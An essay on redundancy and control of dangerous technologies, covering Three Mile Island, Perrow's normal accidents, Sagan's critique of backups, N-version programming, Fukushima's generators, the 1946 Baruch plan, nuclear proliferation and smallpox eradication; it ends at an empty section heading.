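On 28 March 1979 the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Three backup pumps started, but no water got through because workers had left two valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Their instruments also suggested that the reactor had too much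 water, so they cut back the emergency cooling while the reactor was losing water through the open valve. About half the core melted.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents caused by a combination of small faults are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a *complex* system, parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances to pause. A nuclear plant has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely does much harm in another.

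Perrow called these accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they follow from the way a system works. He argued that adding safeguards cannot eliminate them, because each safeguard is another part that can fail, hide a fault or interact with the rest. He concluded that societies should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but could keep and improve systems whose accidents do less harm, such as chemical plants and airlines.

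Perrow's argument is a problem for both the distributed and the concentrated view. The people on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise when faults combine in a way that no rule covers, but everyone has to follow a plan drawn up in advance when events move too fast for improvisation. A nuclear plant needs both this freedom and this discipline, and Perrow thought no organisation could provide them at the same time.

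The theory is hard to test because Perrow offered no precise way to measure complexity or coupling. A long run without accidents could mean that he was wrong, or that an accident has not happened yet.

### The high-reliability school

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began by studying organisations that rarely fail. From the mid-1980s they and their colleagues did fieldwork on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at an electricity company. A carrier's crew launches and lands jets in quick succession on a short, crowded, moving deck, surrounded by fuel and explosives. Many sailors are very young, and much of the crew changes every year, yet serious accidents are rare.

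The researchers explained this partly by redundancy among people. In their account, reproduced in Remembered Sky's *Authority, Redundancy & Coinclusions*, crew members cross-check even small decisions, and if one management unit fails, another can take over. Almost everyone involved in a landing takes part in a "constant loop of conversation and verification", so somebody is likely to catch a mistake. Authority follows rank in routine work, but when flying is busy, the people with the most relevant skills make the decisions, and even the most junior sailor on deck can halt a landing.

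The school's answer to Perrow's dilemma was that officers centralise the goals and procedures through constant training, so the crew can make local decisions that fit together. But the researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not tell how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. Carrier crews also land thousands of aircraft a year and learn from their near misses, and a pilot who approaches badly can usually go round again, whereas nobody gets that much practice at handling a meltdown.

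The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents in the American nuclear arsenal. There had been no accidental war, which is what the high-reliability school would expect. But Sagan found many near misses, some of them caused by the safeguards themselves.

### Sagan's three mechanisms

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that this could backfire and described three ways an added part can undermine the usual case for redundancy.

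*Adding a backup can create a new way for a system to fail.* In the 1960s a radar station at Thule, in Greenland, watched for Soviet missiles. If it went silent, commanders would not know whether it had been attacked or a cable had broken, so the US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling nearby to check. In January 1968 the bomber, which was carrying four hydrogen bombs, crashed about seven miles from the station. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost both sources of information at once and might have assumed an attack (Arms Control Wonk, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, 2009).

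A safety feature also caused an accident at Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit. Its designers worried that molten fuel might collect at the bottom and restart the nuclear reaction, so they fitted metal guides to spread it out and covered them with thin zirconium liners, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. In 1966 liner material came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The group's *Meltdown Proof* adds that the liners were not needed to deal with a meltdown. Workers had noticed abnormally high temperatures that summer but responded by moving fuel assemblies around.

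Sagan's calculation about jet engines, quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, shows when this mechanism outweighs the benefit of a spare. He assumed that 40 per cent of engine failures, such as fires and explosions, disable all the other engines too. Let *q* be the chance that an engine fails on a flight, and suppose that the aircraft can fly on one engine. With *n* engines, the chance of losing all power is roughly

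0.4*nq* + (0.6*q*)ⁿ

Each added engine raises the first term, the risk that one engine destroys the rest, and lowers the second, the risk that all of them fail separately. If *q* is 1 per cent, the total risk is 1 per cent for one engine, 0.8 per cent for two, 1.2 per cent for three and 1.6 per cent for four. Sagan reported that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for its 777.

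In the beta-factor model, extra units eventually stop helping but never make matters worse, because the shared cause is external and adding units does not change its probability. In the engine example, the units themselves are the source of the danger. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) likewise distinguishes failures that one part induces in another from failures with a common external cause, and argues that an earlier article in the same journal overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. The engine example supports both sides, since a second engine adds a source of danger, but two engines are still safer than one as long as fewer than half of failures spread.

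*People relax when they know others are also keeping watch.* Sagan called this social shirking. Unlike spare pumps, people know when they have a backup and can come to rely on it. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Each pilot was supposed to identify the helicopters independently. Carroll (2004) reports in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* that the second pilot could not get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot then assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

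*Operators take more risk because they feel protected.* Sagan called this overcompensation. His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in its booster rockets. On the cold night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that the first ring would seal too slowly, and the company's managers at first supported a delay. In testimony that Farnam Street reproduces, a manager recalled the reply to this concern, which was that the second ring would seal. All four senior managers then withdrew their support for a delay, but the cold had stiffened both rings.

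Many other scholars blame the decision on pressure to launch on schedule, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's rules had gradually led people to accept damage to the rings as normal. These explanations can all be partly true. NASA formally stopped counting the second ring as a dependable backup in 1982, yet people involved in the launch decision still relied on it, which lends some support to Sagan's explanation.

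### More guards and the insider

Sagan applied all three mechanisms to nuclear guards. The first is the most worrying in this case, because a guard who works for the attackers can defeat the other guards. If each guard has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being such an insider, the chance that a force contains at least one rises from 0.5 per cent with five guards to 2 per cent with twenty.

The murder of Indira Gandhi is his best-known illustration. After the Indian prime minister ordered a violent operation against Sikh separatists in June 1984, her security chiefs wanted more guards and considered excluding Sikhs. She refused to exclude them, according to the *Transcript insider threats panel* (2017). In October, two Sikh bodyguards arranged to be on duty together and shot her. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes one as a long-serving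 favourite and the other as a newer guard. The case is weaker evidence than it first appears that adding guards increases risk, because the favourite would have been in a smaller force too.

Sagan also modelled shirking, using an example in which one guard working alone is 75 per cent effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, objected that no public data supported these figures and that a small change to the model gives a very different answer. The table shows the chance of stopping an attack if one effective guard is enough.

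| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard (Sagan) | Each keeps 85% of effectiveness per added guard (Bunn) | Each keeps 95% per added guard (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's assumption implies that two guards are best and six are useless, which is hard to reconcile with the many sites that employ far more. Bunn added that having more guards can improve performance. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, so a larger force might be more willing to fight. It could also adopt a two-person rule, under which nobody is alone with anything critical. A single traitor could decide the outcome if five guards faced three attackers, but probably not if there were twenty guards.

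Bunn accepted Sagan's basic point that guards affect one another and added reasons for it, such as tired staff and hurried background checks. He proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that American plants already stage with laser weapons, although guards who know they are in a test may shirk less than usual. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, went further, arguing that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security. Guards are rarely interchangeable backups. Against a squad of attackers, their efforts add up, as in Hirshleifer's sum rule, and one guard alone may be unable to do the job.

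Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in *How a System Backfires* tested infiltration, shirking and overcompensation separately. Managers in the model keep hiring guards until the site seems secure. Infiltration reduced security because the number of guards outgrew the managers' ability to supervise them. Shirking alone only wasted money, and overcompensation led managers to open more risky sites until security was precarious. Security held up when supervision grew along with the guard force. These results depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, guards in the model never lose more than 45 per cent of their effectiveness through shirking, which rules out the collapse in Sagan's version.

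### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Some backups protect against a failure to act but make a mistaken action more likely. Suppose that two missile detectors err independently, and that each misses 1 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of quiet days. If either can raise the alarm, the pair misses only 0.01 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on about 2 per cent of quiet days. If both must agree, the figures are reversed. A majority vote among three such detectors reduces both error rates to about 0.03 per cent.

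*N-version programming* applies the same idea to software. Separate teams write programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. This avoids a monoculture, but it helps only to the extent that the teams make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar readings whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and all of them succeeded on more than 99 per cent of the inputs.

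Knight and Leveson used each version's failure rate to calculate how many of the million inputs would make two or more versions fail if failures were independent. The answer was about 126, but the actual number was 1,255. In the worst cases, eight versions failed on the same input. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, and could have done so at a much higher one.

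Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, examined the faults to find out why separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs. Some programmers had made the same logical error. Others had made different errors that affected the same inputs, because some cases were harder to get right. Separating the teams could not prevent this, since they all faced the same hard cases.

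Supporters of N-version programming objected that the programmers were students and that the development rules were too loose. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work and their claims. The two researchers had tested one assumption on one problem. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, points out that their conclusion came with many caveats.

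The same data also show that diversity reduced failures. A single version failed on average on about 700 inputs in a million. Across all possible groups of three versions, with a vote counted as lost whenever two or more members failed, the average was about 37 in a million, or 19 times lower. If the versions had failed independently, it would have been about one in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than thirty.

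Wrongly assuming that software versions fail independently matters most where the required reliability is too high to measure. Aircraft designers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* therefore argues that experiments cannot establish that versions fail independently at this level, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

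Cost used to be the other obstacle, because three versions of a program cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. But versions written by the same model may contain the same mistakes.

### Fukushima Daiichi's backup power

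A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling pumps need power for days. Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant on Japan's Pacific coast, could draw this power from the grid or from 13 diesel generators. Batteries could power instruments, valves and some emergency systems. On 11 March 2011, units 1, 2 and 3 were running, while the other three units and one of the generators were down for maintenance.

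At 14:46 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The three running reactors shut down and the 12 available generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high came over the sea wall. The ground was 10 metres above sea level at units 1 to 4 and 13 metres at units 5 and 6.

| Backup | Where it stood | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 water-cooled generators (one in maintenance) | Mostly in turbine-building basements | Lost to flooding, or to the loss of the pumps that brought in seawater for cooling |
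| 2 air-cooled generators, for units 2 and 4 | Ground floor of a separate fuel-storage building | Survived, but the water ruined their switchboards in the basement |
| 1 air-cooled generator, for unit 6 | Its own building, on the higher ground | Survived and kept supplying power |
| Batteries of units 1, 2 and 4 | Basements | Flooded |
| Batteries of units 3, 5 and 6 | About half a floor higher | Survived, though unit 3's ran down within two days |

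If each of the 12 generators had failed independently with a probability of 1 per cent, all 12 would have failed together once in 10²⁴ emergencies. In fact, one wave left only one generator delivering power. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had added the air-cooled generators in the 1990s, and this diversity worked because none of them needed seawater for cooling. But two of them still depended on switchboards below the water line. Backups can fail together if the equipment connecting them to what they serve is exposed to the same hazard.

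The surviving generator supplied unit 6, and workers ran a connection from it to unit 5. Neither reactor's fuel melted. Units 1 to 4 were also connected to their neighbours, but none had power to share, and the fuel in units 1, 2 and 3 melted. An explosion at one unit also set back repairs at another. On 12 March, workers had just connected a mobile power supply when hydrogen exploded at unit 1, damaging the cable and delaying work at unit 2.

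In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, far above the 5.7 metres used in the company's safety planning. TEPCO ordered further study rather than building defences, and gave the regulator the figure only four days before the disaster. The regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. At Onagawa, a plant further north and closer to the earthquake, a different company had built on ground almost 15 metres high. The tsunami there reached about 13 metres, and all three reactors shut down safely.

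Onagawa supports the case for separate decision-makers, because one company's misjudgement did not affect both plants. But people living near Fukushima got no protection from the better judgement of Onagawa's owner. Safety across the two areas depended on the less safe plant, so a regulator that made every owner meet Onagawa's standard would have protected residents better than letting each owner decide separately.

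### When backups work

Physical separation matters because many events that can disable several backups at once are local. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner exploded over Iowa. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems, each with its own pumps and fluid, but their pipes ran close together through the tail, and engine fragments cut all three. After Fukushima, American nuclear operators stored extra pumps and generators in Memphis and Phoenix, more than a thousand miles apart, so that no single flood or earthquake could destroy both stocks.

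*Different designs* protect against a flaw in one type of machine, as the air-cooled generators did against the loss of seawater. Knight and Leveson's result suggests that making the designs solve the problem in different ways is better than giving separate teams the same specification. For example, a mechanical valve can back up a computer by opening under pressure whatever the computer does. Different designs also make the system more complex. Brooker (2019), an engineer who writes about large computer systems, argues that redundancy helps only if the added complexity reduces reliability by less than the spare increases it, and if the system can run in a degraded state after it switches over. A working standby database may still be too slow at first, because its memory does not yet hold the data that users request most often.

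*Separate organisations* are less likely to share a bad assumption, and an independent regulator can insist on action when an owner would prefer further study. But separate organisations can also misunderstand one another. The Black Hawks over Iraq belonged to the army and the fighters to the air force, and the helicopters were using the wrong identification code for the area because nobody had told their crews the right one. Separate organisations therefore need shared procedures, and somebody has to check that both sides use them.

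*Regular testing* finds backups that have stopped working unnoticed, such as a pump behind a closed valve. If a standby generator develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average, a yearly test leaves it broken about 5 per cent of the time, because each fault goes unnoticed for six months on average. A monthly test cuts that to about 0.4 per cent. Such tests would not have revealed the problem at Fukushima, where the generators started normally and then flooded, so operators also have to consider what a single event could destroy.

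Testing a backup system can itself be dangerous. At Chernobyl in April 1986, operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup diesel generators took over. They disabled several safety systems and ran the reactor in an unstable state to carry out the test, and the reactor exploded.

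## The 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy

A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, which can be used in bombs. Backup pumps and generators cannot stop a reactor's owner from making them. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic weapons, proposed that an international body own the dangerous parts of the industry everywhere. This was the main historical attempt to put a dangerous technology under a single authority.

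The plan began with five consultants to the State Department. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power corporation, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. They reported in March 1946 to a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, so their work became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

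### Why inspection would not be enough

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious policy of banning bombs, letting countries develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes, and sending inspectors to check. Much of the work needed for a bomb is also needed for a power station, so an inspector would have to show that someone was misusing a lawful plant. The report cited an estimate that a single plant separating uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in bombs, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked.

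Inspectors would also fall behind, because they could not search for a type of factory they had never heard of. Capable scientists would not want to spend their careers looking for other people's bad faith. The consultants worried most about rivalry, because a country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too, and technical skill could not make up for that.

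Under the plan, only an international Atomic Development Authority could mine uranium. Any other uranium mine would be illegal whatever its purpose, so other countries could treat it as a warning without having to prove what its owner intended. The authority's staff would also run the industry and do research, so they would know what to look for.

### What the authority would own

The consultants divided the industry by how much each activity could contribute to a bomb.

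| The authority alone | Countries and companies, under licence |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Research with radioactive tracers |
| Separating uranium-235 | Small research reactors |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Power reactors using "denatured" fuel |
| Research on atomic explosives | |

A monopoly seemed possible because every known route to a bomb needed uranium, and rich deposits were uncommon. The consultants noted that control would be far harder if clay or iron could be used instead. Bostrom later explored a similar possibility in a thought experiment. The consultants also wanted to centralise as little as security allowed, and estimated that countries and companies could eventually run about half of all atomic power.

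That estimate relied on denaturing, or mixing in material that would make the fuel useless for bombs but still usable in reactors. The consultants admitted that a skilled country could reverse the process. The idea raised so many questions that General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, gathered some of its scientists to assess it within two weeks of publication, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).

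*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the early control plans, concludes that the idea has not held up in practice. Most power reactors today use uranium too dilute for a bomb, but they produce plutonium as they run. Under the consultants' test, many of them would therefore belong in the left-hand column, and the authority would have had to own much more than its designers hoped.

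### Plants in many countries

The authority would have no army that could defend a plant against the country it stood in. Barnard and colleagues expected any United Nations guard to be little more than a token. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries. If one government seized the plants and stockpiles on its soil, others would have similar ones within reach and could respond.

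The plan built redundancy into a centralised system. The plants would have one owner and one set of rules, but they would be far apart, so that countries would still have some protection if the authority collapsed. This partly answers the objection that a single controller is a single point of failure.

But this protection would also have given more countries the means to make bombs. The American delegate who later presented the plan estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but only 12 months or even less after seizing a working plant. If the authority had broken down, several governments might have been within a year of having a bomb, each afraid that another had started first. Countries without a plant would have had to rely on their neighbours.

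The consultants did not specify when the United States would stop making bombs. Under their plan, the country would hand over its knowledge and factories in stages, ending with the details of bomb construction. They expected the American monopoly to end within five to twenty years anyway.

### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

The delegate, a financier named Bernard Baruch, presented a revised plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the authority and the scattered plants but made punishment central. Countries would agree on penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing a plant, and no country could veto them. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block enforcement. Baruch argued that a violator could have a bomb before the Council finished debating.

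Zaidi and Dafoe describe two further changes. Baruch left mining and refining largely to private industry, and he wanted the process to begin with a survey of uranium resources. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to reveal secret information before the United States gave up anything comparable, and the Americans could have abandoned the process halfway with little loss.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six (the National Library of New Zealand's *RUSSIAN VIEWS ON ATOMIC ENERGY*, a press report of the time). Each government would punish its own offenders. Measures to check compliance would come only after the ban was in force, and the veto would remain (OSTI's *international control*). Eelco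 van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, objected that earlier bans on weapons had failed, including one on poisoning wells (Papers Past's *SOVIET’S PROPOSAL*).

Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

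The Soviet position shifted slightly in November 1946, when Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But the inspectors would work within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, which it never received.

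### Why the plan failed

Some accounts stress that the Soviet Union would have been permanently outvoted, because the authority's governing body would decide by majority and the majority sided with the United States (Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations*, 2021). Others stress American fears. The United States was rapidly sending its soldiers home while Soviet troops remained in eastern Europe, so it would not give up the bomb without controls it trusted (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*).

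A third explanation is that Stalin meant to have a bomb whatever anyone offered. He had started a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, in a remark quoted by the Wilson Center, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. The recollection is late, but Gromyko had delivered the Soviet reply, and his account fits the timing of the programme. If he was right, no change to the voting rules would have saved the plan.

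Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. By mid-1946, they argue, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. They consider the argument over the veto strategically irrelevant, as some American critics did at the time. The real penalty for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and a Security Council veto could not stop other countries from fighting.

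The same point shows a weakness in the concentrated view. The authority would have legally owned the dangerous plants, but it would have relied on national armies to deal with a great power that defied it, so it would not have been a singleton. To become one, it would have needed enough force to defeat the United States or the Soviet Union, and neither would have agreed to that.

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote with later technologies in mind, including AI, and some of their lessons favour international control. Proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy when a new technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics has recently failed. Scientists can give such proposals detail and prestige. Hard-headed officials may support them too, though sometimes cynically or only briefly.

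Other lessons concern the people who would write a precisely specified policy. An American war plan from January 1946 assumed 196 atomic bombs when the country had about seven, because secrecy kept the planners from learning the real number. Much of the public believed in a single "atomic secret" that spies could steal, although the basic science was already published and the hard part was industrial. Baruch rewrote the consultants' plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for it. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is one historical episode, known mostly from American sources, so they draw more lessons from how people behaved than from the outcome. The outcome is evidence about how hard it is to create an international atomic authority, but not about whether one would have worked, because none was created.

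### National arsenals and a treaty

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and Britain, France and China followed by 1964. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the number of weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. The main powers came to rely on deterrence. Each tried to protect enough of its weapons from a surprise attack, for example by putting them on submarines, that it could still destroy the attacker.

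In March 1963, when four countries had tested a bomb, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, so the lower number may partly reflect the diplomacy that such warnings encouraged.

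The main diplomatic result was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 and now has about 190 members. It recognises as nuclear-armed the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. In return, they may develop peaceful nuclear energy, and all members agree to negotiate towards disarmament.

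In this mixed system, the rules and the inspectors are international, while the reactors, uranium and bombs belong to national governments or their companies. It is close to the arrangement the consultants thought hopeless, and some of their warnings came true. In the 1980s Iraq worked on a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran enriched uranium (raised its share of uranium-235) to close to weapons grade while inspectors watched. The treaty does not forbid enrichment, so the dispute was about Iran's intentions, a question the 1946 plan would have made unnecessary.

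But the consultants were too pessimistic about what inspection could achieve alongside other safeguards. Dozens of countries could probably build a bomb and have chosen not to. The treaty is only part of the reason. The United States promised to defend many of its allies and pressed some of them, including South Korea and Taiwan, to stop work on nuclear weapons. Suppliers restricted exports of sensitive equipment, and many governments decided that a bomb was not worth having. A country that got past one of these barriers still faced the others, although several of them depended on American power.

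The system does much less to restrain the countries that already have weapons. The world total has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mainly because Washington and Moscow cut their arsenals, either by agreement or unilaterally. New START, the last treaty limiting those two arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023. China, which has never accepted such a limit, had about 600 warheads by 2025 and was adding more. Inspection has weakened too. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer verify where its enriched uranium was.

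### Would more nuclear states mean fewer wars?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought Kennedy's fear was misplaced. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that leaders start wars when they expect to win with bearable losses, and that they often miscalculate. Nuclear weapons make the calculation simple, because an attacker must be confident of destroying all of the other side's weapons when even a few surviving ones could destroy the attacker's cities. A small arsenal can therefore deter a much stronger enemy, even one with many more bombs. Waltz concluded that the slow spread of nuclear weapons would make war less likely.

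Scott Sagan, who also studied redundancy in nuclear arsenals, answered that military organisations, not perfectly rational states, look after the weapons. Officers may favour attacking a rival before its arsenal is ready. A new nuclear power may keep its few weapons where an enemy can find them, which gives both sides a reason to shoot first in a crisis. Its warning systems and safety devices may be poor, and its armed forces may hide their mistakes. The two men set out their positions in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995).

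In terms of the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, Sagan argues that each new arsenal raises *n*, the number of places where a disaster can start. Waltz argues that a rival's arsenal lowers *p*, the chance that any one leader starts a war. Both effects can be real, so the dispute is about how large each one is. The effect on *p* also depends on who holds the weapons, because deterrence works on governments with cities to lose but does little against a group without territory that steals a bomb.

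India and Pakistan are the closest thing to a test case. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and a year later Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir near Kargil, starting a war that killed at least several hundred soldiers. Waltz's supporters point out that India did not cross the line in response and that the fighting stayed limited. Sagan's supporters point out that two nuclear powers fought at all, and that Pakistani generals planned the operation, though how much civilian oversight they had is disputed.

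### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This is weak evidence for the view of Waltz's side that deterrence works, because very different levels of risk could have produced the same record. If the chance of nuclear war had been 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of 81 years without one would be 92 per cent. At ten times that risk, 1 per cent a year, it would still be 44 per cent, and at 2 per cent a year it would be 19 per cent.

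Supporters of a single authority can't draw much support from the record either. They cannot use it to show that national arsenals are too dangerous to keep, and they cannot compare it with a world in which the 1946 plan succeeded. Only a civilisation that survived those years could study them, so nobody could ever examine a record that ended in complete catastrophe.

In a near-accident on 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked with the radar stations and satellites, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes.

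On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to judge whether the warning was real. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

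Defenders of deterrence can argue that the checks worked both times and that nobody wanted to start a war on doubtful evidence. Sagan's supporters can reply that in 1983 much depended on one officer's judgement, and that another might have reported the warning as genuine. Nobody knows whether Soviet ground radar would then have exposed the mistake or whether the leadership would have waited, so even a well-documented near-accident gives no reliable estimate of how close a war was.

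## Smallpox eradication and defence against engineered pathogens

The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree in 1946 on an authority to control atomic energy, but they later worked together to end smallpox. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a worldwide eradication campaign to the World Health Organization (WHO). The Soviet Union donated much of the vaccine, and the United States became the largest donor overall, according to a Center for Global Development case study.

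### A worldwide goal and a local discovery

The campaign that began in 1959 left the work to individual countries. Each was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of its target population, and WHO gave technical help only on request. When Zhdanov made his proposal, smallpox was endemic (constantly present) in 59 countries and territories. In 1966 it was still endemic in 31, according to EBSCO's *World Health Organization Intensifies Its Campaign to Eradicate Smallpox*.

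The 80 per cent target was too low. If a smallpox patient infects five others on average when nobody is immune, the patient still infects one when 80 per cent of people are immune, so the number of cases holds steady. Unvaccinated people also tended to live near one another, so outbreaks could continue in a poor district even if average national coverage was high.

In 1966 WHO's member states approved an intensified programme to eradicate smallpox within ten years. It started on 1 January 1967 under Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, with $2.4 million from WHO's regular budget for the first year. Donors could add cash or supplies and assign them to a particular country, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*. An estimated 10 to 15 million people caught smallpox in 1967.

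The new programme aimed for zero cases. Vaccination totals could not show whether a country had reached zero, so every country needed a system for finding and reporting cases. The 1977 paper *Smallpox eradication* ranks this as the most important part of the strategy. *Principles and lessons from the smallpox eradication programme* (Henderson, 1987) also stresses measurable objectives and quality control, both for the vaccine and for the teams' work.

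The most useful change in method began in eastern Nigeria in December 1966, when William Foege, an American doctor, faced an outbreak without enough vaccine for everyone. He and local staff used missionaries' radios to learn which villages had cases, then vaccinated the people around each case. They found that smallpox was much less contagious than many experts believed and that limited measures could stop an outbreak quickly, as Henderson recalled in Healio (2013). Studies in Pakistan, India and Brazil confirmed these findings.

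This method, called surveillance and containment, suited smallpox unusually well. Almost everyone who caught the disease developed a visible rash, and patients rarely infected others before they felt ill. Each step in a chain of infection took about two weeks, and vaccination within a few days of exposure often still worked. A team that heard about a case early therefore had time to contain the outbreak. Some of Henderson's colleagues wanted to stop mass vaccination altogether. He disagreed, and pointed out that many countries had eliminated smallpox before 1967, while mass vaccination was still the usual method.

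By 1973 smallpox was endemic in only five countries, and the programme concentrated on finding and containing outbreaks there. Health workers in India searched from house to house, and some teams in South Asia vaccinated people by force. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who developed a rash on 26 October 1977 and survived. A year later Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, died of smallpox after working above a laboratory that held the virus. WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

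The programme had a single goal and common standards, as the concentrated view recommends, but WHO could not force a government to take part. The programme depended on local teams to find out what worked and on a central staff to tell the others. Its leaders later wrote that they had only narrowly succeeded, often because of political luck.

### Why the last country matters

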